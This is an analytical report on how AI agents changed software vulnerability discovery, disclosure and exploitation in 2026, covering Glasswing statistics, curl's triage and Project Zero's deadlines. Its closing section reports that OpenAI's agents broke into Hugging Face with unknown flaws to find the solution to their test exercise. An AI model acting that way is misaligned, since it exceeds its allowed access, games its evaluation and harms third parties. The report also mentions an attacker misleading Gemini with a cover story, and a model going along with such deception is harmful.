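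Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes the bugs as latent, meaning they were already in the code. Its examples include a 20-year-old bug and a 15-year-old one. If most of the 423 bugs were like these, Mozilla was clearing a backlog that it can only clear once.

Anthropic says that Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws for Firefox 150 with Claude Mythos Preview as for Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had recently searched much of the same code, so anyone who had judged the supply of flaws by that search would have badly underestimated it. The two searches may have differed in scale, so the change of model may not account for the whole increase.

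Mozilla's chart stops in April, just when a decline would start to be informative. Outsiders can't easily extend it, because Mozilla keeps many reports of fixed security bugs private for a time (Mozilla, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2*, 2026). Mozilla's public advisories are a poor substitute, since a single entry can cover many bugs, but they show that outsiders kept finding serious flaws. Firefox 153, released in July, fixed several that independent researchers had reported, including two that let an attacker escape the browser's protective sandbox (Mozilla, 2026). In August, Firefox 154 fixed memory errors that an OpenAI employee had reported (Mozilla, 2026).

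Other counts rose as well. Chrome 149 and 150 averaged more than 11 times as many security fixes as the previous 23 releases. *The New Reality in Cybersecurity*, by the security consultancy Certitude, compares the number of new CVE entries in early 2026 with the average for the previous six years.

| Count | Before | In 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Firefox security fixes a month | 17 to 31 (2025) | 423 (April) |
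| Chrome security fixes a release | under 47 (previous 23 releases) | 536 (average of 149 and 150) |
| New CVEs a day, all software | 86 (2020 to 2025) | 184 (January to April) |

The number of CVEs had been growing for years, so the recent rise is less dramatic than it looks. In February, FIRST, an international association of security teams, forecast about 59,000 for 2026, or 162 a day. Radware reports that FIRST raised the forecast to about 66,000 in June and named AI-assisted discovery as one of the causes. The new forecast implies that the early 2026 pace of 184 a day will roughly hold, since that pace would produce about 67,000 over the year.

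Most of those first four months came before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and some later figures are higher. WeLiveSecurity reports that Microsoft's monthly updates covered 169 CVEs in April, 118 in May, 571 in June and 622 in July. But only 208 of the June entries were for Microsoft's own products, so the totals are weak evidence about any one program. In November, *AI Vulnerability Finding* (Schneier, 2026) repeated an unsourced claim from social media that 3% of all the critical flaws ever recorded had been found in the previous month. If that is even roughly right, discoveries hadn't begun to slow by October.

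The Linux kernel's record is the hardest to interpret. Radware cites a dataset in which 74% of the critical kernel CVEs (195) date from the first seven months of 2026. But the kernel's developers have issued their own CVE numbers since 2024 and give them to far more fixes than before. The system for rating severity has also changed. The fix for CVE-2019-2215 long went without a CVE number, but a similar fix would probably get one immediately today, which would raise the count without any increase in flaws.

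### How to tell whether flaws are running out

A better test than counting is to compare what independent searchers find. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same method works for flaws:

total ≈ (flaws found by A × flaws found by B) / flaws found by both

The Linux kernel would be a good place to test whether the supply of flaws runs out. Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University described a search of the kernel in a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. According to WeLiveSecurity, the researchers used the 479 kernel flaws that Claude Mythos had reportedly found as their benchmark. With older GPT models, they found about 300. A better workflow raised this to about 600, and training the models on the properties of known flaws raised it to about 1,000.

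If 400 flaws were on both lists, the estimated total would be about 1,200, and the two searches would already have found most of them. If only 40 were on both, the estimate would be about 12,000. WeLiveSecurity doesn't report the overlap. In either case, the true total would probably be higher, because both searches are likely to find the easy flaws first. The estimate would also cover only flaws that such agents can find.

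The Arizona results suggest that the supply of flaws isn't close to running out, since better methods more than tripled the number found without a newer generation of models. The team also found flaws faster than it could write proper reports and propose repairs. When reporting is the bottleneck, the number of fixes can stay level for months while the supply shrinks or grows, so counting fixes is an unreliable way to measure it.

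One piece of evidence suggests that AI systems often find the same flaws. A commenter on the discussion site Hacker News quotes OpenAI as saying that its Codex Security tool independently found the weaknesses behind four of six flaws later fixed in dnsmasq, a small program that manages addresses on many home networks. That is far above the rates that Herr and colleagues found among human researchers. But six flaws in one program is a tiny sample, and OpenAI chose to publish the example. If such a high overlap is typical, it would help maintainers who search first and hurt governments that keep flaws secret.

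Tony Anscombe hopes that discoveries of flaws will peak once agents have worked through the software of the past 30 years and developers check new code before release, though he admits this might be misplaced optimism. He was writing for WeLiveSecurity, a news site owned by ESET, which sells security software.

The supply of flaws may not run out, mainly because developers keep adding new code. Most of the flaws in the OpenBSD study were old, but most of the bugs that Google's fuzzing service found came from recent changes. One explanation is that continuous fuzzing removes the old bugs it can reach, leaving mostly new ones. Agents may do the same for other kinds of flaw, and the number left would then depend on how quickly developers add more.

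AI agents can now add to the number of flaws by writing code, as well as help reduce it by searching code for flaws to fix. In the study of accepted changes by Claude Code, developers reversed them about as often as changes written by people. That is only weak evidence about security, since developers reverse only the mistakes they notice. Even if AI-written code has no more flaws per line than human code, a project that uses AI to write five times as much code needs to find and fix flaws five times as effectively to stay where it was. Some repairs won't count, because they stop a crash but leave the flaw in place, as many did in PatchBench.

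## From a reported flaw to an installed fix

Attackers can use a flaw until the people who run the software install a fix. Before they can, somebody has to check that the flaw is real and tell the maintainers, who then have to write and release a patch. Agents have sped up the search for flaws far more than these later steps, so discovered flaws pile up unfixed.

The best public record of this comes from Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The project began on 7 April 2026, and about 50 partners searched their own software in its first weeks. Anthropic also searched open-source software, and it publishes running totals of what happened to the flaws it found.

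### Open-source flaws in May 2026

By 22 May, the model had found 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. People, most of them at six outside security firms, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202. Anthropic reported that 1,587 of the assessed flaws (90.6%) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) were as serious as the model had estimated.

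Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them, so more flaws were waiting to be reported than were waiting for a patch.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still early in the 90 days that maintainers have before Anthropic publishes the details. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to look for those patches itself. Maintainers were also overloaded. Several told Anthropic so, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

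Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. This average presumably covers only flaws that maintainers had already patched, and so leaves out the slowest cases.

### Reports outpace patches

Anthropic (2026) keeps these totals on a public dashboard. Coopersmith (2026) recorded some of the May figures in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, which allows a comparison with November. Both sets cover flaws of every severity.

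| Open-source findings | 22 May | 2 November | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 14,947 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 3,491 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 | 532 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 | 2,959 |

Over these 164 days, the models produced about 91 new candidates a day, Anthropic reported about 21 and maintainers patched about three. The share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without one tripled. At three patches a day, maintainers would need about four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

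A candidate is a crash or a guess that nobody has checked yet, so the 37,966 candidates may not all be flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic had reported only 1,862 findings after such a review. Some of the other 4,100 or so confirmed findings will be duplicates or flaws that maintainers already knew about, but Anthropic says that many are real bugs it hasn't had the capacity to report.

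Attackers with a similar model may find the unreported flaws, which maintainers can't fix because they haven't heard of them. The list of these flaws would also be valuable to a thief, as the NSA's collection of secret flaws was.

Because reviewers are scarce, Anthropic sends some findings to maintainers without checking them first. These made up 3,225 of the 5,087 reports. Maintainers hear about the flaws sooner but have to check the reports themselves.

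### Is Glasswing a failure?

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the results a "staggering failure". VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, compares the 37,966 findings with the 217 that Anthropic's ledger lists as fixed, or 0.6%. By VulnCheck's count, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between early September and 2 November but only 15 fixes.

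The ledger is a separate list of 7,349 findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. For most of them it shows a hash, a string of characters computed from the text of the report. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can check that the text hasn't changed.

The 217 is too low as a count of patches. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German reply to VulnCheck, points out that Anthropic's dashboard counts 629 patched flaws, of which the ledger lists 217 as fixed. The ledger understates recent progress even more. In September, VulnCheck's researcher Garrity reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) that the dashboard's total was 421, so it rose by 208 in the two months when the ledger gained 15. This may be partly because Anthropic names the project in a ledger entry only after the time limit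 for keeping it secret has passed.

VulnCheck's comparison also includes tens of thousands of candidates that maintainers had never heard of. It measures how much of the model's output has led to a patch, which is a fair way to judge the whole programme. The dashboard's 12% better measures how maintainers respond to the reports they receive.

KIberblick also objects that the ledger covers only the open-source work. If Microsoft or Cisco uses the model to find a flaw in its own software and quietly fixes it, the ledger doesn't record it. These omissions are large. After using the same model, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than the ledger's total for all projects.

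VulnCheck counts 1,654 duplicates in the ledger, up from two in September. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own, so most of the rise reflects the model reporting one bug several times. VulnCheck instead takes the duplicates as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic holds on to them. Garrity's finding that 18 flaws had been patched before Anthropic reported them is better evidence for that concern. VulnCheck also describes an earlier case in which the security company AISLE had found and fixed an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it.

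VulnCheck also doubts the dashboard's claim that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real. The figure covers only the 17% of candidates that outside firms had reviewed. Those firms prioritized the candidates that looked most serious, so a smaller share of the rest may be real. The figure also includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix.

VulnCheck adds that attackers have used only two of the 442 CVE-listed flaws it traces to Anthropic. The flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or the patches may have arrived in time.

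VulnCheck's strongest point, which doesn't depend on the 217, is that seven in eight reported flaws had no known patch by November, even on Anthropic's own figures. KIberblick agrees that the burden falls on maintainers. It compares Glasswing with its own, much smaller search, which reported 120 flaws in 15 projects. Of those flaws, 80% now have fixes, which KIberblick attributes to the checking it does before each report. This is plausible, especially as Anthropic reported about as many flaws per project (7.5, against KIberblick's eight). But the comparison relies on the service's account of its own work, and Glasswing sent many of its reports recently.

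### What the 129,000 flaws are

In October 2026, Anthropic gave a much larger figure for its partners' findings. They verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic separately counted another 5,500 from its open-source scanning. More than 33,000 of the flaws were rated high or critical.

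The 129,000 comes from a survey that only some of the partners answered, so Anthropic expects the true impact to be "at least five times higher". That estimate would be too high if the partners with the most to report were the most likely to answer.

There is no public list to check the survey against, and its figure counts verified flaws, not fixed ones. The figure also can't be compared with CVE counts. VulnCheck reports 93,450 CVEs published in 2026 by early November, across all software, so many of the partners' flaws must have no CVE entry, as you'd expect for flaws in software that a company runs only for itself.

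There are signs that partners release fixes faster. In May, Anthropic noted that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five times as many patches as usual. Companies that own their code can also skip several of the steps that slow open-source reports. So Glasswing could be working well for its partners even as unresolved open-source reports accumulate.

### What 45 reports did to curl

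The curl project had already closed its bug bounty because of AI-written reports when Anthropic's model produced five "confirmed" findings in curl in May 2026. The maintainers spent hours checking them and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability.

In October, curl joined Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that sends unreviewed findings to projects that ask for them. The first email arrived on 5 November and listed 45 vulnerabilities, one of medium and 44 of low severity, along with 23 ordinary bugs. When VulnCheck wrote about them four days later, curl had published 34 of the 45. Of those 34, it had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet decided on nine.

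Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the verdicts on all 45:

| curl's verdict | Reports |
|---|---:|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The "completely wrong" report had the problem backwards. Its suggested patch would have introduced the very vulnerability it warned about.

These results help explain how Anthropic can say that 94% of findings are real while maintainers complain about them. In curl, 41 of the 45 reports (91%) described a genuine problem, close to Anthropic's rate, but only five (11%) described a security problem. An agent can often test whether a bug exists, but whether it matters depends on what the program is supposed to protect against and how people use it, which maintainers know better. Stenberg notes that agents tend to find problems no user has ever run into.

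Curl's figures may be worse than most because the project had recently raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability, and many people had already searched its code. But 80% of these reports turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in 2026.

Claude and maintainers rate severity differently in other projects too. Garrity examined ledger entries that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. A maintainer who sorts reports by the model's rating will therefore treat many minor flaws as urgent.

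Even a correct report takes work to handle. Stenberg entered each of the 45 reports in curl's public bug tracker, spreading them over several days to ease the load on the team. Stenberg found the reports far too long, even when the bug was simple. Some of the proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often somebody had to write the fix by hand. By 18 November, the team had dealt with 30 of the 41 genuine problems.

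That is much faster than the dashboard's 12%, and shows what an active project can do in two weeks. But most of the effort went into minor bugs, and Stenberg says curl may reconsider taking part if later scans find equally trivial ones. He accepts, though, that curl asked for the reports and that someone else with a good model would probably have found the same bugs.

Other evidence on the scanner is more favourable. Professional testers assessed 97 findings of high or critical severity from an early version, in 48 projects. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were genuine but duplicates, and one was invalid. Curl received almost no findings above low severity, which may account for much of the difference. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Pogorelec that Anthropic's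 reports are as good as those from people, and sometimes better. A report with a working exploit is especially useful because an engineer can confirm it immediately.

Duplicate reports also added to maintainers' workload. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that by October Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them. In November the dashboard listed only 3,225. Anthropic says it stopped counting many findings that duplicated its other findings, and some that it had withdrawn. At least a third of the unchecked reports were therefore removed from the count after maintainers had received them.

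Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. That is sensible, but it excludes the projects with the fewest people, which may also be the least searched. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. The money comes as credits, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Credits for running models can help a maintainer test reports and draft patches, but they don't pay for the time someone spends deciding whether a report matters.

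### When a rumour is enough

While a report waits in a queue, its secrecy is users' main protection. Under the usual practice, called coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the maintainers privately and publishes the details only after a patch or a deadline. This works if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime and if attackers need some time to make sense of a patch, but agents have made both conditions less likely to hold.

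In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, who works on the programming language OCaml, described using agents to find an exploitable flaw before the public patch was available, "just by knowing roughly what it was about". Schneier (2026) quotes this account in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, along with Simon Willison's comment that open-source projects need new ways of handling such flaws.

This is one expert's experience with one flaw, so we can't tell from it how often a rumour would be enough. An outsider might also do worse than someone who knows the software. But the result is consistent with the OpenBSD search, where each run cost up to $20 and had about one chance in a thousand of finding the crash. If a hint raised that chance to one in ten (an invented figure), the expected cost of finding the crash would fall from about $20,000 to $200.

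Hints are hard to avoid in open-source projects, where developers discuss and test changes in public. Even a notice with almost no detail may now help an attacker. Willis (2025) announced in July that Google's Project Zero would try publishing the name of the affected product within about a week of reporting a flaw. A product name gives an attacker less information than Madhavapeddy's agents had. It narrows the search very little for something as large as Windows, but it might narrow it a lot for a small library.

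According to a commenter on Schneier's site, Madhavapeddy suggests that projects develop fixes in private, release continuously, and block attacks at the network level until users have the patch. Developing fixes in private would let outsiders check less of the code, but only while a fix is in progress. It would be a much smaller step than closing the source, as Cal.com did.

Curl, by contrast, has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public since 26 October, because of what it calls an "avalanche" of reports. Anyone can now read about these flaws before a fix exists and help to assess and fix them. This makes sense if the flaws are of little use to attackers and keeping them secret takes time that maintainers need for worse problems. A wrong rating does more harm under this rule, because a serious flaw mistaken for a minor one would become public immediately.

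### Shorter deadlines

Project Zero used to give vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, plus 30 days for users to install the patch, before it published the details. Since 13 November 2026, its policy has been to publish 90 days after reporting the flaw, whether or not a fix exists (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). The limit falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

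The effect depends on when the vendor releases its fix. The table gives the number of days users have between the release of a fix and the publication of the flaw's details. A negative number means the details come out before the fix.

| Rule | Fix on day 10 | Fix on day 60 | Fix on day 90 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 90 + 30 (2021 to 2026) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 90 days (from November 2026) | 80 | 30 | 0 |
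| 60 days (from February 2027) | 50 | 0 | −30 |
| 30 days (from January 2028) | 20 | −30 | −60 |

Under the old rule, users had 30 days to install a fix, however long the vendor took to release it. Now, each day sooner that a vendor releases a fix gives its users another day to install it. With a 90-day limit, users of a fast vendor get more than the 30 days they had before.

Silvanovich sees little value in those days, though. Attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that Project Zero assumes it takes them no time, which Silvanovich calls "a reasonable, though imperfect, model". If so, withholding the details after a patch mostly gives users a false sense of safety.

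A different argument supports publishing before a patch exists. Silvanovich thinks several parties are now more likely to find the same flaw while it is secret. That would raise the probability of rediscovery in Rescorla's inequality and strengthen the case for publishing. But publication still reveals the flaw to attackers who hadn't found it. The policy therefore helps mainly by making vendors fix flaws sooner, and it does harm whenever a vendor still misses the deadline.

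Vendors raised this objection when Project Zero consulted them, which is why the limit falls in steps. They also objected that engineers might fix flaws with a deadline before worse flaws without one, and that vendors with no hope of meeting a deadline might stop trying.

The 30-day limit will be hard for some projects. In the earlier study of bugs that Google's fuzzers found in Linux, the median time to a fix was 38 days. If developers took as long over Project Zero's reports, the details of more than half of the bugs would come out before a fix. But the bugs in the study had no such deadline, and developers might have worked faster with one.

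Project Zero does not give vendors more time to fix minor flaws. Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do, but not how likely attackers are to find it. This is true, but the harm a flaw can do is also a reason to keep it secret, so the argument doesn't settle whether every flaw should have the same deadline. The question matters less for Project Zero, which reports only flaws with a demonstrated effect on security, than it would for a scanner that sends 44 low-severity reports at once.

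The new rule also saves Project Zero work. The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. Under the old rule, it had to agree with each vendor on whether a flaw was fixed, often after several exchanges. It will still track fixes and say when one is missing, but the date no longer depends on whether the flaw is fixed. This helps because many patches stop a crash without removing its cause.

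One exception is flaws that attackers are already using, which fall under a separate Google policy. Project Zero says that policy sets a seven-day deadline. Project Zero may also give more time for rare hardware problems, such as the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

Anthropic's rules are looser. Its standard policy is to disclose a flaw after the industry's usual 90 days, or around 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. Unreviewed findings from OSS Scanner have no fixed deadline, as Pogorelec notes, and the 90 days may begin only if Anthropic later validates them. Volunteers therefore face no deadline on 45 reports that are mostly ordinary bugs, but a real flaw among them could stay unfixed indefinitely, and users would have no way of knowing.

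### Waiting for users to install

None of these figures measures how many people are safe. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once maintainers have released a fix, and warns on its dashboard that users may not have installed it widely. Silvanovich calls the time between a fix's release and its installation the "patch gap".

There is little data on that gap. Exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch, according to the credit-rating agency Moody's, as reported by Infosecurity Magazine in October 2026. Owners have the most reason to patch these flaws quickly, so the typical flaw may take longer. The 471-day average for hospital systems is about five times the Moody's figure, but it comes from a different source and may not measure the same thing.

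Once the limit is 30 days, an organisation that takes three months to install a fix will still be exposed when Project Zero publishes the details. Suppose that in 2028 a vendor releases a fix 20 days after a report from Project Zero, and an organisation installs it 90 days later, on day 110. Attackers can study the patch from day 20 and read the full details from day 30, instead of day 50 under the old rule. If attackers need no time to understand a patch, the organisation is exposed to them for 90 days under either rule, and can shorten that only by installing the fix sooner.

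More fixes make this harder if staff have to test each one. Suppose a hospital's team can test and install 40 updates a month and used to receive 30. If agents raise the number it receives to 60, the team falls behind by 20 a month and has 240 uninstalled updates after a year. The effect is smaller when a vendor combines its fixes. Microsoft's 622 fixes in July 2026 came in one monthly round, so the number of installations doesn't grow as fast as the number of flaws. But each round changes more code, so the hospital has more to check before it can trust the update on the computers its wards depend on.

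Anthropic advises software makers to be more persistent with users who run old versions. It also recommends measures that don't depend on any one patch arriving in time, such as safer default settings and thorough logs.

Silvanovich likewise asks vendors to plan how to protect users before a patch is ready. For example, a vendor might temporarily switch off the part of a program that contains the flaw. Users would lose a feature, but a vendor that can do this remotely wouldn't have to wait three months for them to act. This would help little with an old hospital scanner, because its maker may have no way to connect to it.

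## What attackers have done with AI so far

A flaw left unpatched for months does harm only if somebody exploits it. Contests and simulated networks show what AI agents could do for an attacker. Evidence of what attackers have actually done with them is much thinner, and comes from break-ins, captured tools and the records of AI companies.

### The first zero-day exploit credited to AI

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (11 May 2026) describes the first zero-day exploit that the group believes an attacker developed with AI. The exploit was a short program that targeted a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page. It bypassed two-factor authentication, so anyone with a stolen password could log in. Several prominent criminals had teamed up to use it on many victims at once. Google did not name the tool or the criminals.

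The program had long, tutorial-like explanations, textbook formatting and a made-up severity score, all typical of code from a language model. Based on this evidence, Google had "high confidence" that a model had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. It didn't believe the model was its own Gemini.

These signs are good evidence that a model wrote the program, but weaker evidence that the model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. Google also pointed to the type of flaw. A developer had written an exception into the login rules that trusted something it shouldn't have. Fuzzers rarely find logic errors like this, but people can find them by reading the code, as models can.

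The campaign may never have started. Google warned the tool's makers and thinks that discovering the exploit "may have prevented" its use. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own errors probably hindered them. John Hultquist, the Google group's chief analyst, told SiliconANGLE that for every such case Google can trace, there are "probably many more out there".

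### Groups linked to governments

Google has documented state-linked use for longer. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described malicious programs that used AI to change their behaviour while running. The February update, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), mostly described attackers using AI to do familiar tasks faster, such as scouting targets and tricking people.

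By May 2026 some groups were using models to study vulnerabilities. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive requests to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them. Google thinks the group could hardly have managed such a large collection of exploits without AI. A group linked to China gave Gemini a cover story to get help with flaws in home routers. Another suspected Chinese group used ready-made attack agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security company, with little human direction. Google didn't report whether either attack succeeded.

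Russian-linked groups attacked Ukrainian organisations with programs that an AI model had padded with harmless code to disguise them. One program contained 32 checks of the computer's daylight-saving setting that served no other purpose.

In most of these cases, attackers used AI to help with work they already did. The cases come largely from one company, which can see what people ask its model.

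### An attack with nobody directing it

In November 2026, Google reported what it believes is the first attack that AI ran from start to finish. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes how the attackers' system, which Google calls "exploit_agent", watches widely used programs for patches. When one appears, several AI agents work out which flaw it fixes, write an exploit and launch it. Data on the attackers' server suggested that they targeted French media, entertainment and education websites.

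This danger led Project Zero to assume that attackers need no time to understand a patch. The system used flaws that already had fixes, so a website that installed the fixes before the exploit arrived would have been safe from the system.

The attack also fits the argument that agents suit attackers who lose little by failing. Google found that such tools are faster but leave obvious traces. After the makers of PHP, a language behind many websites, patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most didn't work, and AI had probably written them. Defenders may still have to check whether each one works.

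Spies seem willing to accept some of this noise. According to Otto, Google saw attackers use open-source attack agents against an American aerospace organisation and several organisations in Asia. Google also found a group linked to China building an automated system, probably for espionage.

### Are attackers exploiting more flaws?

*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, September 2026) examines whether attacks have become more common, which individual cases can't show. Newly disclosed flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. In those eight months, attackers exploited 141 of the flaws Google tracks, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

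The monthly averages are from *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026). The N-days in the last row are the total minus the zero-days.

| Exploited flaws a month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| N-days | 2.5 | 7 |

N-days nearly tripled and account for 60% of the increase. Zero-days rose much less, apart from a jump to 22 in August. If the monthly average of 11 zero-days includes August, the other seven months averaged about 9.4. Otto gives 11 as the average for the months before August. If that is right, zero-days had already risen by then, and N-days grew somewhat less.

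Google suggests that attackers may find it easier to have AI analyse patches than to look for new zero-days, but the counts don't show how anyone wrote an exploit. In one case, the company Hacktron AI used an agent to find a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more did so within a week. We don't know whether the attackers used AI.

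In VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counts 495 flaws that attackers were first known to have exploited in the first half of 2026. That is 10% more than in the previous six months, while the number of new CVEs grew by 45%. Garrity concludes that early attacks are holding steady and that the effect of AI has been "real but modest".

The two companies count different things. VulnCheck collects reports from many sources and includes old flaws that attackers have only now begun to exploit, so its total for 2025 is 884, seven times Google's. A third of its 2026 cases are in content management systems such as WordPress, which run many websites. Google's study covers flaws that became public and were exploited in the same period, so its count rises more when attackers move quickly to new flaws.

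VulnCheck's own data contain a sign of this. The table uses the counts in its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) to show the time between a flaw's CVE entry and the first evidence of an attack.

| First evidence of attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| On or before the day of the CVE entry | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days later | 9% | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days later | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year later | 36% | 30% |

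Early attacks look steady because the first two rows add up to 38% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. But the second row had 80 flaws in all of 2025 and 75 in half of 2026, so its monthly rate almost doubled. These are the flaws where agents that turn patches into exploits should make a difference. The increase agrees with Google's finding about N-days, though neither set of figures shows that AI was the cause.

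### How quickly attackers exploit a flaw

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimates in Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) that the average time to exploit a flaw is −7 days, meaning that attacks begin a week before the patch. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives earlier averages of 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024. VulnCheck's figure for the first half of 2026 is 80 days, down from 120 in 2025.

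Mandiant measures from the patch's release and uses the mean. VulnCheck measures from the CVE entry, which *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) treats as roughly when defenders learn of a flaw, and uses the median, the middle value. The mean and median can differ widely even for the same data. On a third measure, the time until the US agency CISA lists a flaw as exploited, Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* shows that the median fell from 8.5 to 5 days and the mean from 61 to 28.5 days.

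Zero-days lower both the mean and the median time from patch to exploitation. If attackers exploit five flaws 10, 20, 60, 120 and 300 days after their patches, the median is 60 days and the mean is 102. Adding four zero-days exploited 30 days before a patch lowers the median to 10 days and the mean to 43, even though attackers exploited the original five flaws no faster.

A single long-running zero-day can also make the mean negative. If attackers exploit nine flaws five days after each is patched and a tenth flaw 115 days before its patch, the mean is −7 days. So a hospital can't tell from Mandiant's figure how long it has to install an update.

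This effect caused part of the earlier fall in Mandiant's average, from 32 days in 2021 and 2022 to five in 2023, when 97 of the 138 exploited flaws were zero-days. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* lists the growing share of zero-days as one reason, along with faster attacks on N-days. Both trends began before agents could do much of this work, so AI can't explain most of the fall since 2018.

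The effect may now be reversed. In Google's study, zero-days made up about three quarters of exploited flaws in 2025 and about three fifths in 2026. Mandiant's average for 2026 could therefore rise even if attackers exploit patched flaws faster than ever. In VulnCheck's data, the share of flaws that attackers exploited by the day of the CVE entry also fell. That alone would have raised the median, but the median fell because more of the remaining cases came within a year and fewer involved old flaws.

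### Two flaws out of 442

By November 2026, attackers had exploited two (0.45%) of the 442 CVE-listed flaws that VulnCheck credits Anthropic with finding. VulnCheck treats this as evidence that the warnings around Project Glasswing were exaggerated. In July, Garrity counted 14 exploited flaws (1.3%) among 1,061 that various researchers had found with AI's help.

Garrity compares that 1.3% with a rate of 1.4% for all flaws. But the 1.4% divides every flaw newly known to be exploited, including many old ones, by the number of new CVEs. A better comparison is the share of flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of the CVE entry, which was about 200 of roughly 35,000, or 0.6%, in the first half of 2026. At that rate we would expect two or three of the 442 to be exploited, so attackers seem to treat Anthropic's flaws much like any others. With only two cases, though, the true rate could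 plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 1.6%.

The low number may mean that the flaws were of little use to attackers, like most of the problems that Anthropic's scanner reported to curl, though Google's study gives some reason to doubt this. According to Mascellino, half of the flaws that Google thinks AI discovered would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google attributes much of the difference in risk to researchers using their agents on important systems.

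Patching may also have prevented attacks, since Anthropic reports flaws privately to maintainers before making them public. But many human researchers do the same, and attackers still exploit some of the flaws they find. Testing this explanation would require measuring how quickly users installed fixes for the flaws Anthropic reported, compared with fixes for other flaws.

Or attackers may have exploited more of the flaws without anyone noticing. VulnCheck runs decoy computers to catch attacks, but these caught attacks on only 61 of the 495 flaws known to have been exploited in the first half of 2026. For the rest, VulnCheck relies on other people's reports, which may come months later. Many of the 442 flaws are recent, so the number known to have been exploited will probably rise.

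The figure also leaves out the flaws that matter most if attackers have good agents. Many of Anthropic's unpatched findings have no CVE entry, and a flaw that criminals find with their own AI and keep secret can't be among the 442. The number is still useful evidence against the fear that publishing flaws found by AI would quickly lead to many attacks on them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The clearest demonstration of what agents can do to a real company came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the solution to their test exercise. No criminal was involved, and the agents used previously unknown flaws. Otto adds that the agents didn't appear to be aiming at specific targets.

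This is stronger evidence than the attacks on AISI's simulated networks, because nobody had prepared Hugging Face's systems for a test. It removes most of the doubt that agents can find and use zero-days against a real company.

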